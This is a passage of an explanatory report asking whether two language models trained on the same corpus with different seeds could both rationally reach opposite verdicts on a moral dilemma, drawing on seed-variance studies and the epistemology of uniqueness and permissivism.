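# Can two AI models trained on the same data rationally reach opposite moral verdicts?

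## What are the two training runs, and what is asked about them?

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, disagree about whether the same evidence can make more than one attitude to a claim rational. Some accept the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to any claim. Permissivists think that some bodies of evidence allow more than one. The usual examples involve people. Smith (2023) opens *Permissivism* with jurors who have followed the same trial for weeks, and asks whether two of them could rationally disagree about the defendant's guilt.

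Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, make a cleaner test than jurors, who all come to court with different memories. A developer can train two models on exactly the same text, changing only a number that determines the random choices made in training, and may find that they give opposite answers to a moral question. Could both answers be rational?

### Corpus, weights and seed

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The numbers inside that arithmetic, often billions of them, are the model's weights. The corpus is all the text used to train the model, and a training run is one complete process of fitting the weights to the corpus. The training software starts a run by setting the weights to random numbers, called the initial weights. It then takes a small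 batch of examples from the corpus, uses the network to predict each next word, measures how far the predictions are from the actual words, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with new batches until it has worked through the corpus, once or several times. The resulting weights are the finished model.

Training software sets the initial weights and shuffles the examples at random. The random-looking numbers it uses usually come from a generator that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, a 2021 paper, describes training as a procedure that produces a model from a random state, and it uses "random seed" and "initial parameters" interchangeably because the first tends to determine the second. Other researchers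 treat the seed and the order of the examples as separate factors. In *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher et al. (2023) counted 35 papers on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples; 20 of them examined the seed and 11 the order of the data.

*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) points out that two runs with the same software seed can still produce different models, because the hardware adds variation that the code cannot control. The example below ignores this variation and treats the seed as the only difference between the runs.

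"Seed" also has a second use. When a trained model produces an answer, the software normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, and a seed also controls that draw. One model can therefore answer "wrong" to a question and "permissible" when asked again a minute later. Konigsberg's undated draft *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* calls this intra-model pseudo-disagreement. From here on, "seed" means the training seed, and "disagreement" means disagreement between two models with different weights.

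Machine-learning researchers call it multiplicity when many equally good models disagree about individual cases. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) calls this a "curious case of arbitrariness" in its subtitle.

### A promise to a dying friend

The example and its numbers are invented. Someone promises a dying friend to spend the friend's savings on a memorial. After the friend dies, it turns out that the money would pay for medical care for strangers who would otherwise go without. Is it wrong to break a promise to a dying friend when breaking it would help strangers?

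A developer trains two models on the same corpus, using a different random seed for each. Run A produces a model with credence 0.9 that breaking the promise is wrong, and run B produces one with credence 0.1. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). In plain terms, the verdict is "wrong" for run A's model and "permissible" for run B's.

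The gap between 0.1 and 0.9 is deliberately wide, because no sensible margin of error would cover it. If the runs had ended at 0.70 and 0.72, one could accept that the evidence supports one exact figure and still excuse a believer for being slightly off. Titelbaum and Kopec describe a position of this kind in *Plausible Permissivism*.

Roger White gave uniqueness its best-known wording in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005). He wrote that, given one's total evidence, "there is a unique rational doxastic attitude that one can take ...". Doxastic attitudes include belief, disbelief, suspended judgment and particular credences. Total evidence is everything the believer has that bears on the claim, though philosophers dispute what counts as having evidence. White's sentence implies that there is always exactly one rational attitude. Richard Feldman, whom White was following, wrote "at most one",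 which, as Titelbaum and Kopec note, leaves room for situations in which no attitude is rational. Feldman's weaker wording is safer to test. Philosophers distinguish finer versions, but this simple one is enough to state the problem.

Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, stress that uniqueness is a universal claim and permissivism an existential one. A single case in which one body of evidence allows more than one rational attitude toward a claim therefore refutes uniqueness. A permissivist can still agree that the evidence about a fair coin allows only one rational attitude.

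If uniqueness is true and runs A and B have the same total evidence, at most one of their verdicts is rational. Possibly neither is, since the evidence might support a credence of 0.5. If permissivism is true, that doesn't settle whether both verdicts about the promise are rational, because this may be one of the cases where the evidence permits only one option. Anyone who wants to defend both runs has to show that the evidence permits both verdicts.

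Searches found no published work that applies this debate to trained models, so the application to seeds is this report's own. Konigsberg comes closest, observing that two models with the same corpus and different random seeds will encode different probability distributions. But his subject is Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two ideal reasoners with the same starting probabilities cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, and he never mentions uniqueness or permissivism. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, asks whether an AI agent should drop a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) applies ideas from the epistemology of disagreement to the design of AI systems.

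### True, reliably produced, rational

A verdict is true if it matches the facts. If there are moral facts and they do not vary with who is judging, then "breaking the promise is wrong" and "breaking the promise is not wrong" cannot both be true. A credence can be nearer to the truth or farther from it, though it is not strictly true or false. If breaking the promise is wrong, run A is 0.1 from the truth and run B is 0.9 from it; if it is permissible, the distances swap, so one run is far off in either case.

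A process is reliable if most of the verdicts it produces, over many questions, are true. Two reliable processes can still disagree on a particular question. Suppose each run gives the right verdict on 90 of every 100 moral questions. If their mistakes never fall on the same question, they disagree on 20 of the 100, and on each of those 20 one run is right and the other wrong. The promise could be one of the 20. Conversely, two runs that disagreed on 40 questions in 100 would have to make at least 40 mistakes between them. Counting disagreements therefore gives a minimum number of errors, even though nobody has an agreed answer key for moral questions.

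Whether a verdict is rational depends on how it relates to the believer's evidence. As Smith notes, a rational belief can be false when the evidence is misleading. For example, a juror who convicts because of fingerprints that the police skillfully planted has a reasonable but false belief. A true belief can also be irrational, as when another juror thinks the defendant innocent because he has a kind face and is right by luck.

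At most one of the two verdicts is true, but it doesn't follow that at most one is rational, because a false verdict can be rational, as the planted fingerprints show. Suppose a third juror sleeps through the fingerprint testimony and hears only a strong alibi. He rationally believes that the defendant is innocent while the first juror rationally believes the opposite, so contradictory beliefs can both be rational.

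This does not resolve the case of runs A and B, because the jurors had different evidence. Defenders of uniqueness and permissivists disagree about whether the same thing can happen when the evidence is the same, and the existence of moral facts does not settle that dispute for either side. Truth is still relevant to it. Smith calls it a foundational assumption of epistemology that rational beliefs do better than irrational ones in terms of accuracy, and critics of permissivism build on that link.

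### Does a model believe anything?

Uniqueness and permissivism are claims about believers. If a language model has no beliefs, then neither run's verdict is rational or irrational, just as a thermometer's reading is neither. This report assumes that a model has beliefs in a thin functional sense. Saying that run A's model has credence 0.9 means that a single number, near 0.9, accounts for how the model answers, advises and chooses across many prompts where the promise matters. This assumption leaves open whether the model is conscious or understands anything.

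The main reason for it comes from an experiment by Smolin and Wilder (2026), reported in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment had turned out. They made 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability, some for a plain decision, and some for a choice under stated costs or betting odds. They then hid some of the answers, inferred a single degree of belief from the rest, and used it to predict the hidden answers.

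The predictions were good for highly capable models, with a concordance index between 0.8 and 0.95. This index measures how often the predictions put cases in the right order (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The predictions were much worse for weaker models. The result fits the philosophical view called interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

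Konigsberg argues that a model's output distribution does not represent credences, because it assigns probabilities to strings of words, whereas a credence is a probability for a claim about the world. A model may produce the sentence "the probability of rain is 70%" because that string is a likely continuation of the prompt, even if nothing in the model assigns 0.7 to rain. He adds that a model computes each answer afresh, while a believer would revise an earlier view, and that it has no stake in the matter. Some researchers have found internal states in models that track whether statements are true, but he replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also denies that these systems have "unified beliefs", and recommends keeping words such as "belief" for "carefully specified functional roles".

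The experiment somewhat weakens Konigsberg's first point. In capable models, an answer of "70%" helps predict whether the model accepts a bet at given odds in response to a differently worded prompt, which would be odd if "70%" were only a likely string. His other points stand, but they count against a richer notion of belief than the thin one. The thin notion is compatible with the recommendation in *Six misconceptions* because it is a specified functional role.

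None of the three domains was moral, however, and each had recorded answers, so it is an extrapolation to assume that one number would also account for a model's answers about promises. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred belief shifts as it reasons through a problem. The figures 0.9 and 0.1 should therefore represent the belief each model settles on when it considers the question afresh.

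A steady credence can also be irrational. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compared language models with the norms of Bayesian epistemology, which describes rational belief in terms of probability. The models' confidence responded as it should to supporting evidence, but not to contrary or irrelevant evidence. A real model might therefore be less than fully rational for reasons unrelated to its seed. Runs A and B are idealised in this respect too. Neither has any defect, except perhaps one revealed by their disagreement.

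Readers who reject even thin beliefs can still ask of the promise whether one believer with the runs' evidence could rationally hold 0.9 and another with the same evidence could rationally hold 0.1. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) also avoids assuming that AI systems have real beliefs. It proposes norms for how they weigh evidence and express confidence, and applies those norms to their observable behaviour.

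## How much do a model's verdicts change when only the seed changes?

It is still an open empirical question whether a new seed could push two real models as far apart on a moral verdict as the invented credences of 0.9 and 0.1. But researchers understand how a seed alters a finished model, and they have measured its effect on other kinds of answer.

### How the start and the order change the result

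The loss is the prediction error that training reduces. At each step, the software calculates the slope of the loss at the current weights and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and the loss (w² − 1)². The loss is zero, a perfect fit, at w = 1 and w = −1, with a hump between them at w = 0. The slope at any point is 4w(w² − 1). If w starts at 0.1, the slope is −0.396, and a step size of 0.1 moves the weight up to about 0.140. After two steps it is 0.194, and after ten it is 0.99. If w starts at −0.1, the slopes and weights all have the opposite sign, and the weight ends at −1. The starting points are only 0.2 apart, but they lead to opposite solutions that fit the data equally well.

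The two solutions make the same predictions on the training data, because those predictions depend only on w². They differ on a new question whose answer depends on w itself. If a positive weight made the model answer "wrong" and a negative one made it answer "permissible", the random start would determine the verdict. A real network has far more weights, and many different settings of them fit the corpus about equally well. The seed probably matters most for questions that the corpus leaves unsettled, and a hard moral dilemma may well be one of these.

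Changing only the order of the training examples can change the final weights. Let the loss on an example x be ½(w − x)², so the slope is w − x. With a step size of 0.5, each step moves w halfway towards the current example. Suppose w starts at 0 and the corpus has two examples, 1 and 0. If 1 comes first, w goes to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. If 0 comes first, w stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. Both runs use each example once, but they end at different values because the latest example always has the most influence.

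That gap shrinks quickly with the size of the step. In general it is the square of the step size, so a step of 0.1 gives 0.09 in one order and 0.10 in the other. If the loss had a single lowest point, small steps would leave order with little influence. It has more influence near a hump like the one in the first example, where a slight push from the early examples can decide which side the weight comes down on. (Whether it could ever be rational for order to decide a verdict is a separate question.)

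### When two runs share a seed

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds each 0.4 to 100 in turn, the result is 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

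The same thing happens throughout training, at a much finer scale. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, a report from the company Gensyn, explain that a graphics processor (GPU) may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern specific to that hardware, whereas an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Someone who follows a published training recipe exactly will therefore end with slightly different weights. Different kinds of processor also generate different random numbers from the same seed. The Gensyn team fixed the order of the additions and made each random draw depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence. They then released a model with 1.6 billion weights, and outsiders can repeat any step of its training exactly on ordinary hardware. Without such measures, repeat runs on one device usually match, according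 to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but nothing makes two types of GPU add in the same order.

Even differences this small can change a network's answers, as Summers and Dinneen (2021) showed in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a small network to sort pictures into ten categories, changing one source of randomness at a time and running each version 100 times. Every version got about 90% of the test pictures right. Two networks with different initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of the pictures. Two networks with the same initial weights and the same order of examples, differing only through low-level variation in the GPU software, disagreed on 10.5%.

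Summers and Dinneen then changed only one weight, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. In their example, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten percentage points after three passes through the training images. By the end of training their accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0% and 90.1%. Over many such runs, a one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as any other source of randomness. Summers and Dinneen attribute this to the instability of training: small differences grow, as they do for a weight near the hump. They found the same pattern in a small language model, where two runs with different initial weights disagreed on 17.3% of predictions.

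These networks are tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that the promise example doesn't depend on a difference in seed. Runs A and B could have shared a seed and diverged through rounding differences alone.

### Similar scores, different answers

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the text of a large corpus. Fine-tuning and other post-training come later. A seed can vary at either stage, but pretraining seeds matter most here because runs A and B differ from the start.

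*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public set of such runs on a single corpus. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs of each on the Pile, a collection of English documents about 300 billion tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The seed changed both the initial weights and the contents of the batches. Because the software shuffles documents before joining them and cutting the result into sequences, the seed also changed where the cuts fell.

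Average scores on multiple-choice tests were mostly steady across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs fell outside the normal range, both at the largest model size and both after sudden spikes in the loss. Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Between seeds, κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions where chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs pick the same answer 62.5% of the time.

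Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to follow how this happens. They compared the probabilities each model gives to every possible next token, rather than its chosen answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. In a choice between two options, the divergence is about 0.001 if the models give the first option probabilities of 0.70 and 0.72, and about 1.76 if they give it 0.9 and 0.1.

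At the start, all the models give nearly equal probabilities to every token, so their predictions are close together. The predictions move closer still as the models learn how common each word is. From about step 256 to step 2,000, the models begin to use context and their predictions move sharply apart, even as each model gets better at predicting the text. Fehlauer and colleagues found this surprising. The runs all approach the same target, but each in its own way. After that, the predictions slowly move closer again. This happens faster for the larger models, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they began.

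The averages hide differences between types of words. Runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they ended further apart than they had started. A verdict on an unusual dilemma depends on the words on which runs agreed less, though none of the tests was a moral one. The researchers also compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assigned to pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The pattern over training was broadly the same. This method could be applied directly to a pair such as "this is wrong" and "this is permissible".

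In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small experiments can identify the best corpus for a large model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes of up to a billion weights and with three seeds each. At the largest size, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs on the same corpus reached two percentage points for some corpora. That is enough to mislead someone who compares two similar corpora using one run of each. But it is a poor measure of how often two runs answer the same question differently, because they can get different questions wrong and still have similar accuracy.

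In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and Llama3.2-3B on a dozen language tasks, training each model ten times per task with different seeds. They measured both accuracy and how often each pair of resulting models gave the same answer. Agreement ranged from 65%, for RoBERTa-large on a task about causes and effects, to 98%, for Llama3.2-3B on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The yes-or-no task BoolQ is nearest in form to a moral verdict. On it, Llama3.2-3B averaged 72.5% correct, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points between seeds, yet two versions gave opposite answers to 19% of the questions.

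Fine-tuning seeds also shift dispositions that have no simple right answer. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned each model with three seeds and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. The bias scores varied somewhat from seed to seed, slightly more than factual knowledge did. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data between models, the original pretrained model predicted the pattern of biases better than the fine-tuning data did.

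That last result doesn't show that the corpus matters more than chance. Each pretrained model in the experiment came from one pretraining run, so we can't separate the effects of its corpus, architecture and seed. Doing so takes several pretraining runs on the same corpus. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used such runs. The correlation in which requests small models refused was 0.81 across pretraining seeds on one corpus, compared with 0.98 across post-trained copies of a single run.

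### Moral verdicts

Refusals are the closest thing to moral verdicts that anyone has compared across pretraining seeds. Searches of the web and of preprints since 2025 found no study that compared moral verdicts themselves, so any figure for how often two models that differ only in their pretraining seed disagree about right and wrong would be a guess.

There is some reason to think that pretraining seeds could affect a model's moral verdicts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven families of models for internal features that correspond to moral concerns such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. The features were already present after pretraining, and post-training only altered them. If that is right, a random difference in pretraining could give two models different moral leanings before post-training begins. But families of models differ in much more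 than their seeds. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies weigh moral concerns differently, but could not determine at what stage of training the differences arise.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used three seeds to repeat its post-training experiments on one attribute, "party", which is close to a value. When the training examples were unbalanced, post-training amplified the imbalance under all three seeds, though the size of the effect varied. So the broad direction of a preference can stay the same when the post-training seed changes, at least when the data push clearly one way, which they may not do in the promise example.

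Comparing models that differ in much more than their seed gives a rough sense of scale. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models from four developers on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models chose among five verdicts, such as that the narrator was at fault or that nobody was. Each pair of models agreed on between 63% and 77% of the dilemmas, with an average of 71%. Two models trained on the same data would probably agree more often, but nobody has checked.

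### Subtracting a model's disagreement with itself

In the same study, each model judged every dilemma three times, with no change to the question. The three verdicts were not all the same in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. It would therefore be easy to overstate a seed effect. Because the software draws words at random, even two identical models would seem to disagree on some dilemmas if a researcher asked each of them once.

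Two models' answers can differ partly because each model is inconsistent with itself, and this part can be subtracted. Suppose run A's model answers "wrong" with probability p and run B's with probability q, and otherwise they answer "permissible". Two answers from A's model differ with probability 2p(1 − p), two from B's with probability 2q(1 − q), and one from each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves (p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, single answers from the two models differ 26% of the time, but 25 of those 26 percentage points come from the models' inconsistency. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, they differ 82% of the time, and inconsistency accounts for 18 of those points.

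Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted disagreement among three answers, so their range of 4–13% also has to be adjusted before it can serve as the noise figure for a comparison of two. With two possible verdicts, three answers will include a disagreement 1.5 times as often as two will, which makes the range for a pair roughly 3–9%. If two seeds gave different verdicts on 8% of dilemmas, that could be entirely noise, depending on the model.

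Always choosing the most likely answer would remove most of this noise, but it would exaggerate small differences between models. Two models that answer "wrong" with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would give opposite verdicts every time. It is better to ask each model many times and compare how often each one answers "wrong".

The wording of the question needs to vary as well. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, retelling a dilemma from another point of view without changing the conflict altered 24% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt altered 22.5%. Two seeds might give different verdicts on one phrasing but agree on average over twenty. Only a difference that persists across phrasings would be a difference in credence, in the thin sense that applies to runs A and B.

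### The size of the models

Anyone could run this test now on the public multi-seed models, but the result would be hard to interpret because those models are small. The largest *PolyPythias* models have 410 million weights, and the largest *DataDecide* models have a billion. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models that judged the Reddit dilemmas, is about 175 times the size of the largest *PolyPythias* models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a suite of ten runs at 7 billion weights, but its makers have not released the checkpoints. Training a large model with ten seeds means paying for ten full training runs.

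Larger models tend to converge again, which suggests that seed effects might shrink with size. But Fehlauer and colleagues observed this convergence only on ordinary text, in models with between 14 million and 410 million weights. It might not hold for dilemmas on which the corpus is divided.

Small models also have trouble meeting the conditions of the promise example. On several of the harder tests, every model in *PolyPythias* did no better than random guessing. Smolin and Wilder's method, which predicts a model's behaviour from a single degree of belief, worked much worse for weaker models. Two small models that gave opposite answers about the promise might be guessing, in which case neither would have a credence that could be rational.

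## Do the two runs have the same evidence?

Suppose the models from runs A and B are large and capable, and their credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are settled views rather than guesses. Uniqueness counts against one of them only if they have the same total evidence. Two people who disagree almost never have the same total evidence, and defenders of uniqueness rely on this. White (2005) points out in a note that jurors bring different background beliefs to court, so hearing the same testimony does not give them the same evidence. Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, reply similarly about paleontologists who disagree over what killed the dinosaurs, since each of them knows things that never appeared in the latest journals. Ross (2021), in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, imagines two jurors, only one of whom learned before the trial that people who act in a certain way are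 giving dishonest testimony.

This reply doesn't seem to apply to two training runs. Both models started as random numbers, with no prior experience, and were trained on exactly the same text. If their evidence differs, the difference must have arisen during training or later.

Ross takes the nearest published case from the philosopher Jason Decker. Two initially identical agents pop into existence, one on Earth and one on a duplicate of Earth, and have exactly the same experiences. One comes to believe that the world consists of physical objects, and the other that it contains only minds and their ideas. Ross replies that such beliefs rest on arguments, so the example has to stipulate that both agents know the same arguments. Even then, he sees little reason to call both ideally rational, meaning free of any mistake about what the evidence supports. One could be "subideally" rational, that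 is, sensible but subtly mistaken.

One advantage of the runs over Decker's example is that the seed explains why they diverge, while nothing in his story explains why identical agents do. But a philosopher can stipulate which arguments an imaginary agent knows, whereas with real models we would have to find out.

### What remains of the corpus

The finished model does not contain the text it trained on. The largest *PolyPythias* models trained on roughly 730 tokens for every weight. Even if each token carried only one bit of information, each weight would have to store about 730 bits, and it has only 16 or 32.

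It is therefore unclear whose evidence we should compare. The training process uses every document, but it is a procedure and has no credence about promises. The finished model has one, at least in the thin sense, but no longer has access to the documents.

People are often in a similar position. Suppose a woman believes that a certain mushroom is poisonous. She learned this years ago from a good field guide, which she no longer remembers reading. Most of us would still call her belief rational, although she can't say what it is based on. One explanation is that the belief was rational when she formed it and stays rational until she meets a reason to doubt it. Another is that she now seems to remember that the mushroom is poisonous, and that this is evidence enough. If the first explanation is right, runs A and B have the same evidence because they were trained on the same corpus. If the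 second is right, they have the same evidence only if the same things remain in both models.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the woman once had the belief and its grounds at the same time, and no stage of the model ever had both. Each batch changed the weights slightly and was then gone, and the early weights encoded no view about promises. Childhood learning may be a closer match. An adult's strong feelings about promises may come from thousands of remarks that she couldn't repeat, many of which she heard before she had any opinion on the subject.

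### The corpus, or what the model retained

On the simplest account, a run's evidence is its training corpus, regardless of the order of the documents. If so, A and B have the same evidence, and uniqueness implies that at most one of their verdicts is rational.

But this view credits a believer with evidence that the believer does not have. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson distinguishes the evidence that exists somewhere in the world from the evidence that a particular believer can draw on. A juror who sleeps through the fingerprint testimony does not have the fingerprints as evidence, even though the court presented them. One could hold the juror responsible for evidence he ought to have taken in, but that reasoning seems a poor fit for a model, whose weights have no room for the whole corpus.

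A second account therefore counts only the information that the finished model retains. On this account, the runs probably do have different evidence. Ross says that jurors with different memories have different evidence, and this applies to models even though White's point about earlier experience does not. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs with different seeds diverge on rare words, so A and B probably didn't keep exactly the same obscure details. Suppose one document in the corpus describes a family that fell apart after a son broke a promise to his dying mother. If A can recount the story and B cannot, A has evidence that B lacks.

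If uniqueness is true, meaning that there is a single rational set of starting probabilities, then slight differences in what the two models remember can't by themselves justify a gap this wide. A's odds that breaking the promise is wrong are 9 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, so A's odds are 81 times B's. If B has everything that A has except for a few lost items, those items together would have to be 81 times as probable if breaking the promise is wrong as they would be if it is permissible. An obscure family story is nowhere near that strong. Ten independent items could produce the gap if each favoured "wrong" by a factor of about 1.55, but B would have to lose all ten. If the seed determines haphazardly what a model loses, the losses should fall on both sides of the question and largely cancel out.

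The retention account also has a difficulty, because the same weights store both a model's facts and its habits of weighing them. One could therefore describe a difference in weights either as a difference in evidence or as a difference in epistemic standards, a believer's way of weighing evidence. The choice matters because, under Uniqueness, opposite verdicts can both be rational only if the evidence differs.

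An experiment could roughly separate differences in evidence from differences in weighing. Researchers could ask both models, many times and in many phrasings, for the facts, cases and arguments on each side of the promise question. They would also have to check whether each model recognises the items that only the other one offered, because a model may have learned a fact that it doesn't mention. Then they could put the missing items into the prompt. If the verdicts moved closer together, the difference in evidence explained at least part of the disagreement. If both models had the same items and still answered 0.9 and 0.1, the disagreement would come mostly from how they weigh the evidence.

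### What each model knows

Williamson has a more demanding account, E = K, on which a person's total evidence is all the truths that person knows. He derives it from how we use evidence. We rule out hypotheses that are inconsistent with our evidence, favor the hypothesis that best explains it, and calculate the probability of a hypothesis given it. False evidence would rule out some true hypotheses, so evidence has to be true. Since truths never contradict each other, two believers can't have contradictory evidence.

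Williamson doesn't discuss machines, but if a model can have beliefs in the thin sense, it can presumably know things in a thin sense too. His account then differs from the retention account in how it treats falsehoods. Suppose run B's model has absorbed from the corpus the false claim that dying people rarely care whether others keep promises to them. On the retention account this claim is evidence, because the model retained it. On Williamson's account it isn't, because nobody can know something false. It might help to excuse the verdict "permissible", but it gives that verdict no support.

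If A knows that breaking the promise is wrong, then this verdict is itself part of A's evidence. It is not part of B's, since B doesn't believe it. But the probability of any claim, given evidence that includes it, is 1. Greco and Hedden describe a version of Williamson's picture on which a believer's credences ought to equal such probabilities, so A's credence should then be 1, not 0.9. If A's evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.9, then A does not know that breaking the promise is wrong, and its verdict adds nothing to its evidence.

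If A knows its verdict and has credence 1 in it, however, the two models have different evidence, and uniqueness no longer implies that one of them is irrational. Greco and Hedden discuss a possible case with this structure, in which someone doesn't believe a claim but would know it if she came to believe it. She could rationally come to believe it or rationally continue not to believe it. They hold that this is compatible with uniqueness, because uniqueness concerns states of belief, not moves between them, and each state fits the evidence she would have in it.

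This helps only one of the runs, because at most one verdict is true, so at most one can be known. It also leaves unclear how A could come to know its verdict. If the two models otherwise have the same evidence, and it supports a credence of 0.1 in A's verdict, then A knows something that its other evidence made improbable. The paper *K ⊈ E* (2017) raises a related objection to Williamson. If everything a person knows counts as evidence, then each conclusion she comes to know by inference becomes part of her evidence for the next, and her evidence can grow step by step in a way that looks illegitimate.

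Williamson also accepts that believers often cannot tell what their evidence is. His example is a zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra. The visitor thinks he knows he saw a zebra, and so thinks this is part of his evidence, but he is wrong on both counts. If the same is true of models, we can't settle whether A and B have the same evidence by asking them what they know.

Williamson separates whether a person's evidence supports a belief from whether good habits produced it. Someone who sees an illusory bloodstain on a knife, perhaps because a demon is deceiving her, comes to believe the knife is bloody just as she would in ordinary life. Her habits are good and her circumstances are unlucky, but her evidence doesn't support her belief. One could say something similar about B, the run that gets the question wrong, if training usually produces sound verdicts and an unlucky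 seed produced B's. But that wouldn't amount to calling B's verdict rational in the sense that matters for uniqueness.

### How things seem

Phenomenal conservatism, a view associated with the philosopher Michael Huemer, gives a larger role to how things seem to the believer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* gives his central thesis: if a claim seems true to someone, that person thereby has at least some justification for believing it, unless something defeats the justification. A claim can seem true through the senses, memory, introspection or the intellect, as when someone reflects on the claim that nothing is completely blue and red at once. Moral intuitions fit naturally into the intellectual group. The thesis is about justification, but it becomes an account of evidence if we count appearances as evidence.

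We might say that a claim seems true to a model, in the thin sense, if the model is inclined to accept it before reasoning about it. This inclination must be distinct from the model's final credence, just as two lines can seem unequal to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. We can apply this distinction to models because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred belief shifts as it reasons.

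Williamson complains that philosophers who treat intuitions as evidence often leave it unclear whether the evidence is the claim a person intuits or the fact that she intuits it. If the evidence is the claim, run A's evidence includes "breaking the promise is wrong" and run B's includes the opposite, so one of them has false evidence. If the evidence is the fact of having the intuition, both runs can have true evidence, because the act does seem wrong to A and permissible to B.

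If intuitions are taken in the second way, they could explain the whole gap between the runs. Suppose that everything else the models retained supports a credence of 0.5 that the act is wrong, and that an intuition on this sort of question is right nine times out of ten, whichever verdict is correct. Conditionalization is the rule that the new credence in a claim should equal the old credence in it given the new evidence. Under this rule, a model to which the act seems wrong should move from 0.5 to 0.9, and a model to which it seems permissible should move from 0.5 to 0.1. Both models would have weighed their evidence in the same way, and a defender of uniqueness could call both rational.

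The calculation assumes that intuitions are right nine times out of ten. If half of all seeds would produce a model to which the act seems wrong, whether or not it is wrong, the intuition is no evidence either way, and both models should stay at 0.5. Phenomenal conservatism does not require believers to establish first that their intuitions are reliable. Philosophers dispute whether it can be combined with the rules of probability, and Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio criticise it partly by working out what it implies when believers update by conditionalization.

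Williamson objects that such theories are too generous. A Holocaust denier who is consistent and blinkered enough may have beliefs that fit very well with how things seem to him, yet he lacks evidence for them. Similarly, a seed might happen to produce a model to which cruelty seemed fine. If evidence consisted only of appearances, that model would have some justification for approving of cruelty, and the corpus would matter only so far as it had shaped what seemed true to the model.

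### A run's own reasoning

In *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, Titelbaum and Kopec consider another way evidence might come to differ. In their Reasoning Room example, ten people have the same evidence about each question but reason about it by different, mostly reliable methods, and on every question one of them disagrees with the rest. Titelbaum and Kopec think the dissenter and the others can all be rational. A defender of uniqueness could agree and still deny that the case is permissive.

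According to the defence, people who start with the same evidence, E, gain new evidence by judging what it supports. Someone who judges that E supports a hypothesis H now has E′, which is E together with the fact that she made this judgment. The dissenter, who judges that E supports not-H, has E*, which is E together with the fact that he made his. Their evidence now differs, so uniqueness allows their beliefs to differ.

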